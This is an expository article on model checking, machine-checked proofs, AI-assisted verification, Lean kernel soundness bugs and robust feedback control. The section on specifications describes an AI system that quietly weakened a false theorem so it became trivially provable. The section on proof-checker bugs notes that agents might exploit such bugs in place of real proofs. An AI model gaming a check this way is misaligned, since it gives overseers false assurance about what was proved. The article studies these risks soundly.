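A property can be true without being inductive. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley gives the example of a program with two numbers, x and y, that both start at 1. Each round adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y, so y never falls below 1. But the induction fails because the property y ≥ 1 allows the state x = −1, y = 1, from which the next value of y is 0. Bradley calls such a state, which the program never reaches, a counterexample to induction.

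A stronger property solves the problem. The lemma x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, since x starts at 1 and only grows. Given the lemma, y never decreases, so y ≥ 1 follows by induction.

One way to avoid searching for lemmas is k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k consecutive states and shows that it holds in the next. A bounded search checks the first k states of every run. If the checker considers only paths without repeated states, k-induction can prove every true safety property of a finite model, but the necessary k can be enormous. In Bradley's program, no k is large enough if the numbers are unbounded. With k = 2, for instance, the unreachable run that starts at x = −2, y = 3 has y-values 3, 1 and 0, and similar runs break the induction step for every larger k.

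In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, McMillan (2003) instead extracts information from failed searches for bugs. A SAT solver can produce a proof that a formula has no solution. McMillan splits the unrolled formula into part A, with the starting condition and the first step, and part B, with the remaining steps and the bad states. The two parts share only the variables that describe the state s₁. A simple procedure turns the solver's proof into an interpolant, a formula about s₁ that follows from A and contradicts B.

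The interpolant follows from A, so it is true of every state the system can reach in one step and is therefore an over-approximation of those states. It also contradicts B, so no state that satisfies it can reach a bad state in the remaining steps. The checker adds all the states that satisfy the interpolant to the starting set and repeats the procedure. If a round adds no new states, no step leads out of the set, and the set contains no bad state, which proves the property for paths of every length. If the solver instead finds a path from the enlarged set to a bad state, that path may begin in an unreachable state, so the checker starts again with a larger k.

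McMillan tested the method on 20 true properties of part of a Sun microprocessor. It proved 19 of them, while a BDD-based checker proved none within half an hour each. Engineers had originally verified these properties with BDDs, using handwritten instructions for removing irrelevant logic. McMillan deleted the instructions and added a neighbouring unit to make the problems hard. The comparison therefore mostly shows that interpolation is much better than BDD-based checking at ignoring irrelevant logic without human help.

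IC3, which Bradley introduced in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011), produces the lemmas automatically and needs no unrolling. Engineers also call it property-directed reachability. It maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ contains the starting states, and each Fᵢ contains every state reachable in at most i steps, perhaps along with some unreachable ones. The algorithm works as follows:

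1. The solver looks for a state in Fₖ that has a bad successor. Such a state is a counterexample to induction.
2. If there is one, IC3 tries to show that the system cannot reach it within k steps. This may require dealing with its predecessors first, and their predecessors in turn. If the chain leads back to a starting state, it is a real counterexample to the property.
3. Otherwise IC3 learns a lemma that excludes the state, and removes the excluded states from the sets for which the lemma holds.
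4. When no state in Fₖ has a bad successor, IC3 adds a new set to the sequence and carries forward every lemma that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of them, and the property is proved.

A circuit with 300 latches has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable states, too many to exclude one at a time. A lemma that specifies the value of every latch excludes only one state, so IC3 drops as many latches from the lemma as it can while the induction still works. For example, the lemma "latch 3 is off or latch 7 is on" excludes a quarter of all conceivable states.

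Een, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* (their name for IC3), judged the algorithm stronger than interpolation on industrial problems. Bradley acknowledges that bounded model checking often finds bugs faster, although industrial users have found deep bugs with IC3 that other formal techniques missed. IC3 does badly when a proof needs an unmanageable number of lemmas.

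Researchers also adapt IC3 to particular kinds of problem. *SecIC3* (2026) uses it to prove that secret data in a chip doesn't influence what an outsider can observe. Such a proof compares two copies of the chip, which squares the number of states. The tool completed proofs up to 49 times faster than standard versions of IC3 by exploiting the symmetry between the copies. In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a language model rewrites the rules of thumb that guide IC3's search, and the system checks proofs and counterexamples before it accepts a change.

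*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that rIC3, the winning tool on circuit-level safety problems, solved 274 of 330 within an hour each, with 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. Of the 594 safety and liveness problems at that level, 86 were solved by no entrant. The organisers had removed safety problems that every entrant could solve in ten seconds, so these failure rates are higher than they would be on a typical collection of circuits.

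### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

Engineers can also shrink the model by leaving out details. An abstraction merges many states of the full model into one abstract state. Starting states must map to the abstract starting state, merged states must agree on the basic facts mentioned in the property being checked, and every step of the full model must have a matching abstract step. These conditions ensure that every path of the full model has a matching path in the abstract one.

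This gives the preservation theorem, which states that any universal property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the full model. A universal property concerns all paths and never requires that some path exists, so every LTL property is universal. The theorem does not cover "the car can always get back to clear", because that property requires a path back to exist, and the abstract model may contain one that the full model lacks.

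The converse of the theorem is false, because a property can fail on the abstract model and still hold on the full one. Like any over-approximation, the abstract model can produce spurious counterexamples, which are violations that cannot occur in the full model. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated their removal. The method, CEGAR, builds a coarse abstraction from the program's control structure and checks it. If the property holds there, the proof is complete. If not, the checker replays the counterexample on the full model. The bug is real if the replay succeeds; otherwise, the point of failure shows where the abstraction is too coarse.

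Suppose, as before, that the brake controller's sensor can restart when it detects an obstacle, but the restart now sets a flag. If the car detects an obstacle while the flag is set, it always brakes. The controller also keeps an event log with 1,024 possible positions, so with five modes and two flag values, the full model has 10,240 states. The property is still that braking always follows an obstacle.

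The first abstraction keeps only the five modes. It has the familiar counterexample in which the car alternates forever between "obstacle seen" and "sensor restarting". Replaying this counterexample on the full model fails after one restart, because the flag is now set and the car can only move to braking. The abstract state "obstacle seen" had merged states that can lead to a restart with states that cannot.

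The checker therefore splits that state in two according to the flag. In the new model, a restart leads only to "obstacle seen, flag set", which leads only to braking. This removes the loop, so the property holds. It also holds in the full model, by the preservation theorem. The checker needed only six abstract states and did not use the log.

CEGAR works well when a property depends on a small part of the system. If the property depends on almost all of it, successive refinements put the details back until the abstract model is nearly as large as the original. For programs with infinitely many states, the refinements may never end.

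### Checking the parts separately

Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million states together, but only 2,000 if a checker can examine them separately. The obstacle is that a component rarely works in every environment. A brake controller cannot respond to obstacles that its sensor doesn't report. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this dependence explicit:

- The controller brakes in time, assuming that the sensor reports every obstacle within three steps.
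- The sensor reports every obstacle within three steps.
- Therefore the controller and sensor together brake in time.

The checker verifies the first two statements separately, and the third follows. The rule can fail if each component's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose the sensor will eventually send a signal if the controller does, and the controller will eventually send one if the sensor does. Both statements are true even if each component waits forever for the other, so they don't prove that either sends a signal. For safety properties, such circular arguments can be valid, because an induction over time can show that neither component is the first to violate its guarantee.

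In the final part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Joseph Sifakis says that the approach has not met initial expectations. The main problem is finding an assumption that is strong enough for the controller's proof to succeed but weak enough for the sensor to satisfy. Algorithms can sometimes construct one, but this may take as much computation as checking the whole system at once. Sifakis expects any general theory of compositional verification to be "highly intractable" and "of theoretical interest only", and recommends looking for results about particular kinds of property and system.

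Successful examples fit that advice. The Sun processor properties that McMillan used as benchmarks came from a compositional verification. McMillan's thesis on the cache protocol goes further and proves properties for any number of processors. The proof is by induction on the number of components. The user has to devise a process that stands in for all the others, and the computer checks that it is suitable.

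## Model checking and machine-checked proof in software projects

Counterexample-guided refinement reached working programmers through Microsoft, which used it to check device drivers. A driver lets Windows operate a piece of hardware such as a printer, and usually comes from the hardware's manufacturer. Many drivers run inside the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research started SLAM, a model checker that checks whether drivers follow the rules for calling Windows' internal functions.

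One rule is that a driver holding a lock must release it before acquiring it again. A standard example from the project is a loop that works like this:

1. Acquire the lock and copy the packet counter.
2. If a request is waiting, release the lock, handle the request and add one to the counter.
3. If the counter now differs from the copy, go back to step 1. Otherwise release the lock and finish.

SLAM translates the driver into a Boolean program, which has the same branches and loops but only true-or-false variables. The first version of this program tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, so its loop can repeat when no request is waiting and acquire the lock twice. In the real driver, the loop would end because the counter hasn't changed. SLAM therefore adds a variable for whether the counter equals its copy, which is enough to show that the rule holds without tracking the counter's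 value.

Ball, Levin and Rajamani's *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) reports that an early version of SLAM found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers. Microsoft had already tested these samples well, and manufacturers often copied code from them. Microsoft released the tool to driver developers in 2006 as Static Driver Verifier. According to a 2010 paper, false alarms in its second version were under 4 per cent. The tool succeeded partly because it checked only a narrow set of rules, such as those for using locks, and not whether a driver did its job correctly, such as printing the right page.

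### Designs at Amazon

Amazon's engineers used model checking on designs instead of code. They wrote the designs in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing transition systems in ordinary mathematical notation, or in PlusCal, which looks more like a program and translates into TLA+. The model checker TLC visits the states one by one, which limits it to small instances, such as three servers exchanging a few messages.

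Newcombe and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, list these results:

| System | Part modelled | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps |
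| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | No bug found, but one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and proof that an optimisation was safe |

The model checker TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug in DynamoDB that could lose customers' data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the bug, and its shortest error trace had 35 steps. The engineer who checked the design had learned TLA+ and written the model in a couple of weeks. Others at Amazon, including new graduates, got useful results after two or three weeks.

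The engineers missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because they had checked its model only for safety. The larger gap was between design and code. Newcombe and colleagues write that "we do not know" whether the running program implements the verified design.

### The seL4 proof

The seL4 project closed that gap for one program, but with much more effort. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers at the Australian research institute NICTA used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof people write in it. The proof shows that, for every input, the C code does only what the specification allows.

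The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) estimate in *seL4* that about 9 of those years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort found another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, because the team had already verified the design that the C programmers followed.

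The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Even with those assumptions, it gave a far stronger guarantee than model checking a design, but such a proof was far too expensive for most companies.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected language models to change these economics. A model can write nonsense in a proof without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Ten months later, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a large-scale test of this idea. The AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

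The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software on semi-random inputs. For each library, programmers had already written small test programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. A fuzzer runs such a program on millions of strings and detects crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned what each test was meant to check into a theorem about all strings up to a size limit.

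EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the theorems cover. For one of the 239 test programs, the theorem has roughly this form:

- **Input:** any string of bytes smaller than 64 MB.
- **Program:** the test program and library, compiled into one single-threaded program for RISC-V processors.
- **Environment:** a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
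- **Conclusion:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could replace the proof. The theorem is about the compiled program, so a compiler error cannot invalidate it, as one could have invalidated the original seL4 result. It doesn't apply to a copy of the library compiled for a laptop's processor, which is a different program. It also doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers, so an XML reader that discarded its input and exited would satisfy it.

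The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET also reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. Some theorems therefore hold for a patched library but not for the version people had installed. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets that Claude could not prove.

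In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved much richer properties of a single program, the library that implements encryption in the messaging app Signal. They verified its unmodified machine code. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which a crash-free program could easily lack. It means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages.

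### Raft and trace validation

Both projects model only single-threaded code. In a distributed system, many computers run at once and their messages can arrive in any order, so engineers still mostly verify designs rather than code. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), from the software-testing company Antithesis, describes an attempt to connect such a design to real code. Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of the same log on several servers, which elect a leader to decide the order of new entries.

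Antithesis found bugs in every major Raft implementation it tested, although researchers had proved the protocol correct years earlier. Programmers had departed from the protocol's assumptions, redesigned parts of it for speed, or added features that the proof didn't cover. The company therefore set out to model two Raft libraries as written, one from etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores its settings, and one from the software company HashiCorp.

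Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote the TLA+ models. People chose the features and scenarios and reviewed the safety properties. The models cover several extensions of Raft, such as handing leadership to a chosen server. The etcd model also covers changes to the set of servers, which etcd deliberately handles differently from the published protocol.

Antithesis used trace validation to check whether the models matched the code. The running program records what it does, and a checker looks for a path through the model that matches the recording. Suppose a server votes for candidate B, crashes, restarts, and votes for C in the same election. If the model allows only one vote per election, no path matches. Either the library lost its record of the first vote when it crashed, which is a serious bug, or the model misdescribes what the library is meant to do. An engineer has to decide which.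 Recordings rarely include every variable, so the checker usually fills in the missing values with any that the model permits.

Trace validation examines only recorded runs, and a model that allows any behavior passes it trivially. Such a model cannot be proved safe, however, because it allows two leaders at once. A very restrictive model is easy to prove safe but fails to match real runs. Requiring a model to pass both checks is therefore much more demanding than requiring either one.

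Antithesis alternated between model checking, testing the libraries and attempting proofs, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team patched the bugs and revised the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the models. The final proofs cover the designs with those fixes and workarounds. They show, among other things, that an election never produces two leaders and that servers never apply different entries at the same position in the log. These are safety properties, so a cluster that never elected a leader would also satisfy them.

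### What is left for finite-state checking

Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building model checkers for TLA+, argued in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (August 2026) that cheap proofs undermine the main reason for using model checkers like TLC. Engineers used to choose between proving a design correct, which took a great deal of work, and model-checking it, which gave perhaps 80 per cent of the confidence for about 20 per cent of the effort. Theorems about software tend to need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics, which suits automated provers, and an engineer can now pay a company for a decent chance of getting a complete proof. The proof may be impossible for anyone to understand, but Helwer doesn't consider this much of a drawback if the proof checker is trustworthy.

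Helwer uses "finite-state" checking to mean visiting states one by one, and considers it to have been technically obsolete since symbolic methods took off in the mid-1990s. It survived because any programmer can understand it. If a search takes too long, the engineer can estimate the number of states and shrink the model. Symbolic tools are more powerful, but a small change to a formula can turn a check that takes under a second into one that never finishes. Helwer predicts that being easy to understand won't be enough to keep finite-state tools relevant.

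Helwer sees two remaining uses, model-based testing and trace validation, both of which involve testing real programs. In model-based testing, the model generates test cases that push the program into many different states. Both methods are laborious to set up because hardly any existing systems were built with such testing in mind.

The Raft project, three months later, supports Helwer on trace validation. It also suggests that model checking can find mistakes before anyone tries to prove a design correct, a use Helwer leaves out. An automated prover could also prove that a design is faulty, but a short list of steps leading to two leaders is easier for an engineer to act on. However, the 80/20 argument looks much weaker than it did in 2025. A proof can cover any number of servers, not just the three that TLC can check.

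### Specifications become the expensive part

A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions. People can ignore the proof, however long it is, but they still have to read the theorem and the definitions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that easily produced proofs have therefore moved the bottleneck to checking whether the model matches the code and whether the specification matches what people want, which no proof checker can do.

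For Signal, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what each machine instruction does. Lean, the proof assistant they used, checks the proof. But a mistake in the specifications or definitions could make the whole result meaningless, so people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

Language models write fluent specifications that often don't match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft library. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the model from the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. Specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on conformance to the code. In another case, a model of the coordination service ZooKeeper kept old votes that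 the real program overwrites.

Small changes to a theorem can also make it useless. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true and easy to prove. An AI agent rewarded for completed proofs has an incentive to make such changes, since weakening the theorem is often easier than finding the bug.

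Even a skilled engineer has many choices to make before proving anything. For a queue that several threads share, the engineer has to decide whether to prove that items leave in the order they arrived, that no thread waits forever, or only that memory stays intact. The engineer also has to decide whether to account for the computer running out of memory. Each combination of choices gives a different theorem, and a tool can give a valid proof of the wrong one.

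To make the model match the code, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator that follows fixed rules. An engineer who fixes a faulty rule can correct every translation that used it, whereas fixing one AI-written model does not improve the next. It takes less work to check the match by running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Andrews and Zhang (2026) did this in *Formalizing CPython* for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote its functions in Lean, and the researchers tested each Lean version against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16 per cent of CPython. The project has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

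### Bugs in the proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have long believed this, and no one has found an exception. Like most proof assistants, Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which must approve every proof. Kleppmann had written in 2025 that it was "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker.

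Lean's chief architect explained the cause in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of data, including types nested inside other types. To process a nested type, the kernel builds a simplified copy of it. If none of the type's fields used a parameter, that parameter disappeared from the copy, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide a meaningless expression in that parameter and use it to prove the statement "False". Every statement follows from "False", so the bug could produce a "proof" of any theorem, which is why programmers call such an error a soundness bug.

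Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity as medium. Ordinary users would not have hit the bug by accident, because Lean's front end catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. Exploiting it requires a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel. The bug therefore mattered most to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, including AI agents. It also got past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking such proofs, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. An advisory published through Openwall (2026) told organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their proofs. The bug didn't affect the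 123-library project, because it used a different proof assistant, Rocq.

Lean users can also run a second, independently written checker. The main one, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but the version Kumar used accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed only days earlier. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against the whole approach, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, gave some counterevidence. An OpenAI cybersecurity system had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs were found by deliberate searching, though, so they are weak evidence of how often a second checker would protect an unsuspecting user.

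AI has made such bugs easier to find. A week before the Collatz bug became public, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof it was asked for. As of December 2026, Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

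Breitner responded by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and prove it consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of "False". De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The consistency proof builds a model of Lean's logic in set theory and assumes that this set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains.

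A verified checker also depends on a compiler and a runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified program exposed a buffer overflow in that runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version has a different compiler and runtime, so an error would have to occur in both to let a false proof through.

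Some bugs don't involve the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found that a fault in how Lean extracts part of a string could make a nonsensical proof appear on screen marked as checked.

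## Feedback that tolerates modelling error: margins, small gain and H-infinity

A theorem about machine code can describe a processor almost exactly, because manufacturers build processors to follow a written rule for each instruction. There are no such written rules for brake pads or the air around a wing. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) note in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* that a model of a physical system is accurate only for some range of inputs. Engineers rarely state this range, since "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory". Robust control therefore measures how far a plant can differ from its model before the closed loop becomes unstable.

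### Gain margin and phase margin

If the input to a stable linear system is a steady sine wave, the output eventually becomes a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a delay. The gain is the output's size divided by the input's, and the phase is the delay measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. Both depend on the frequency, which control engineers give in radians per second (rad/s). One cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.

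Engineers can judge how close a closed loop is to instability by considering what would happen if they cut it at one point and sent a sine wave through the controller and the plant. A complex number L describes how the wave returns at each frequency. Its size is the gain around the loop and its angle is the phase. Feedback subtracts the returning wave. If L = −1 at some frequency, the wave returns at full size but upside down, so subtracting it adds the original wave again. The wave then sustains itself without any input, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

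The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before L reaches −1. For example, a cruise control that subtracts k times the error at each correction becomes unstable at k = 2, so a setting of k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 4. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that would bring L to −1. A loop with a phase margin of 45° at 10 rad/s tolerates about 0.08 seconds of unexpected delay, perhaps from a slow sensor.

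*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the typical margins required for flight control as 45° of phase and 6 decibels of gain, a factor of two up or down. According to the military specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote, such margins allow for modelling errors, changes due to weather, manufacturing and ageing, and maintenance mistakes.

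Each margin measures a change in only one quantity, so a loop can have good gain and phase margins and still become unstable when both gain and phase change slightly at once. The shortest distance from L to −1, over all frequencies, accounts for simultaneous changes. A distance of 0.5 guarantees that the loop stays stable if the gain doubles or the phase shifts by about 29°. Grauer reports that aerospace engineers typically recommend a distance between 0.5 and 0.75.

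### Margins from full measurement

In the 1960s control engineers began to compute controllers by optimisation. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the cost

J = ∫ ( xᵀQx + uᵀRu ) dt

where x is the deviation of the state from its target, u is the command, and Q and R are weights that the designer chooses. A large Q penalises deviations and a large R penalises effort. The best controller is simply u = −Kx, and the constant matrix K comes from solving a quadratic matrix equation called a Riccati equation.

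The cost has no term for modelling error, but the regulator tolerates a lot of it. Rudolf Kalman showed that with a single command, L never comes closer than distance 1 to the critical point −1. The loop therefore stays stable if the plant responds half as strongly as the model, or any number of times more strongly. It also tolerates a phase shift of up to 60°.

The simplest example is an unstable plant with one state, dx/dt = x + u, and cost ∫(qx² + u²)dt. The optimal control is u = −Kx with K = 1 + √(1 + q), which is never below 2. If the true plant responds m times as strongly to commands, the closed loop is dx/dt = (1 − mK)x. The loop is stable whenever m is above 1/K, which is at most one half.

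Such a guarantee saves work when one controller design has to cover many operating conditions. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design with another method for suppressing wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of an aircraft. The other method's margins were just as large on the plant studied, but the LQR margins hold automatically at every combination of speed and altitude that a production design covers.

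With several commands, Lehtomaki and colleagues require R to be diagonal for the guarantee to hold, and they construct an example with vanishingly small margins when it isn't. They also point out that the response of physical hardware always falls off too quickly at high frequencies to satisfy Kalman's inequality, so an infinite gain margin exists only in the model.

Computers issue commands at separate moments, which adds another problem. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a discrete-time example in which the gain margin is arbitrarily small even though the controller measures the full state. Suppose a plant's deviation x grows tenfold between samples, so that the next deviation is 10x + u, where u is the command. If the design puts almost no penalty on control effort, the optimal command is close to −10x, which cancels the deviation in one step. When the command's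 effect is m times as strong as modelled, the next deviation is 10(1 − m)x, and the loop is stable only if m is between 0.9 and 1.1.

### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors rarely measure every state, so the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design uses a Kalman filter to estimate the missing ones. The filter runs a copy of the model with the same commands as the plant and keeps correcting it with the noisy measurements. The LQR gain K multiplies the estimated state instead of the true one. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

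Engineers naturally hoped that the LQR margins would survive. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter with a counterexample and a three-word abstract: "There are none." The plant has two states and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are random noise, and m is the true strength of the command, which the model takes to be 1. The designer chooses a weight q on (x₁ + x₂)² and assumes an intensity σ for the noise w. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The closed loop can be stable only if

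d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92 (the complete stability test raises this limit to about 0.93). The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. A motor just over 1 per cent stronger than its data sheet therefore destabilises the optimal design. If sensors measured both states, the same f would work for every m above 0.2.

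Making the design more aggressive has opposite effects on the two controllers:

| q = σ | f = d | LQR is stable for | Upper limit on m for LQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4 | m above 0.5 | 1.0625 |
| 60 | 10 | m above 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 9,600 | 100 | m above 0.02 | 1.0001 |

The LQG cost averages over random noise but assumes that the equations are correct. If the plant responds more strongly than the filter's model predicts, the filter corrects its estimates as if noise had caused the difference. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQR margins survive if the filter's model is also updated to match the changed plant. Otherwise the margins hold only at a point inside the controller, where the designer has little use for them, and not at the input to the physical plant.

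Doyle's result means that engineers have to check each LQG controller for fragility, though not every one is fragile. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins. In one approach, engineers add fictitious noise at the plant's input when they design the filter, which makes the filter rely less on the model's response to commands. The design is then no longer optimal for the real noise.

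The problem still arises. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) applies LQG to an alignment system at LIGO, whose detectors measure tiny distortions of space. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had poor phase margins. The margins got worse as the design gave more weight to the distance at which the detector could observe merging neutron stars.

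### The small-gain theorem

Suppose two stable systems feed each other in a loop. The first multiplies the size of any signal by at most a, and the second by at most b. The small-gain theorem states that the loop is stable if ab is less than 1. A disturbance of size 1 returns after one trip around the loop with size at most ab, after two trips with size at most (ab)², and so on. The total is at most

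1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

which is 2 if ab is one half. With "size" defined by a signal's total energy, the argument doesn't even require the systems to be linear.

Applied directly to a plant and its controller, the theorem is of little use, since feedback usually needs a large gain around the loop to work well. Engineers instead separate the plant into the model and its error. If P is the model and engineers know the plant to within 20 per cent at every frequency, the true plant is P(1 + Δ), where Δ is some unknown stable system with a gain of at most 0.2. Everything else in the loop, including the model and the controller, forms a second system connected to Δ. Apart from a sign, its response is

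T = L/(1 + L)

If the loop is stable with the nominal plant, the theorem guarantees stability for every plant in the set as long as 0.2 × |T| is below 1 at every frequency, which means |T| must stay below 5.

For the cruise control with k of at least 1, |T| is largest for a signal that changes sign at every correction, where it equals k/(2 − k). A setting of k = 1.5 gives 3, which passes, and k = 1.8 gives 9, which fails. The limit is k = 1.67, the same as for a car that responds up to 20 per cent more strongly than expected. But the small-gain result covers many more cars, including ones whose error depends on frequency because their engines lag behind fast commands. In Doyle's example with f = d = 10, |T| reaches 100, so the theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 1 per cent.

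Modelling error is rarely a uniform 20 per cent across all frequencies. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese write in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones, where vibrations and small delays matter. The designer can describe this with an error bound W that depends on frequency, and the condition becomes |WT| < 1. If W rises to 2 at high frequencies, |T| has to be below 0.5 there, so the controller must respond only weakly to fast signals. Lall (2001), in *LFTs and robustness*, considers bounding the absolute difference between plant and model instead, which allows a large relative error wherever the plant's response is small.

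For a single loop and this kind of uncertainty set, the test is exact. If |T| reaches 5 at some frequency, one of the allowed errors has the right phase to make the loop unstable. The test is pessimistic when the engineer knows more about the error than the set describes. In the one-state LQR example with K = 2, the largest |T| is 2, so the theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 50 per cent in either direction. The loop actually stays stable however much the plant's strength increases, but the theorem cannot be used to show this because its set also contains errors that shift the phase. The pessimism often gets worse when several parts of a system are uncertain at once.

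### The H-infinity norm and synthesis

The H-infinity norm of a stable system is its worst-case amplification over all frequencies:

‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of σmax[G(jω)]

For one input and one output, σmax is the gain at frequency ω. With several inputs or outputs, it is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all combinations of inputs. The norm of T in Doyle's example is 100, but the small-gain condition for a 20 per cent error is ‖T‖∞ < 5. LQG instead minimises the H2 norm, a kind of average over frequencies, which can be small even if the gain has a high peak at one frequency.

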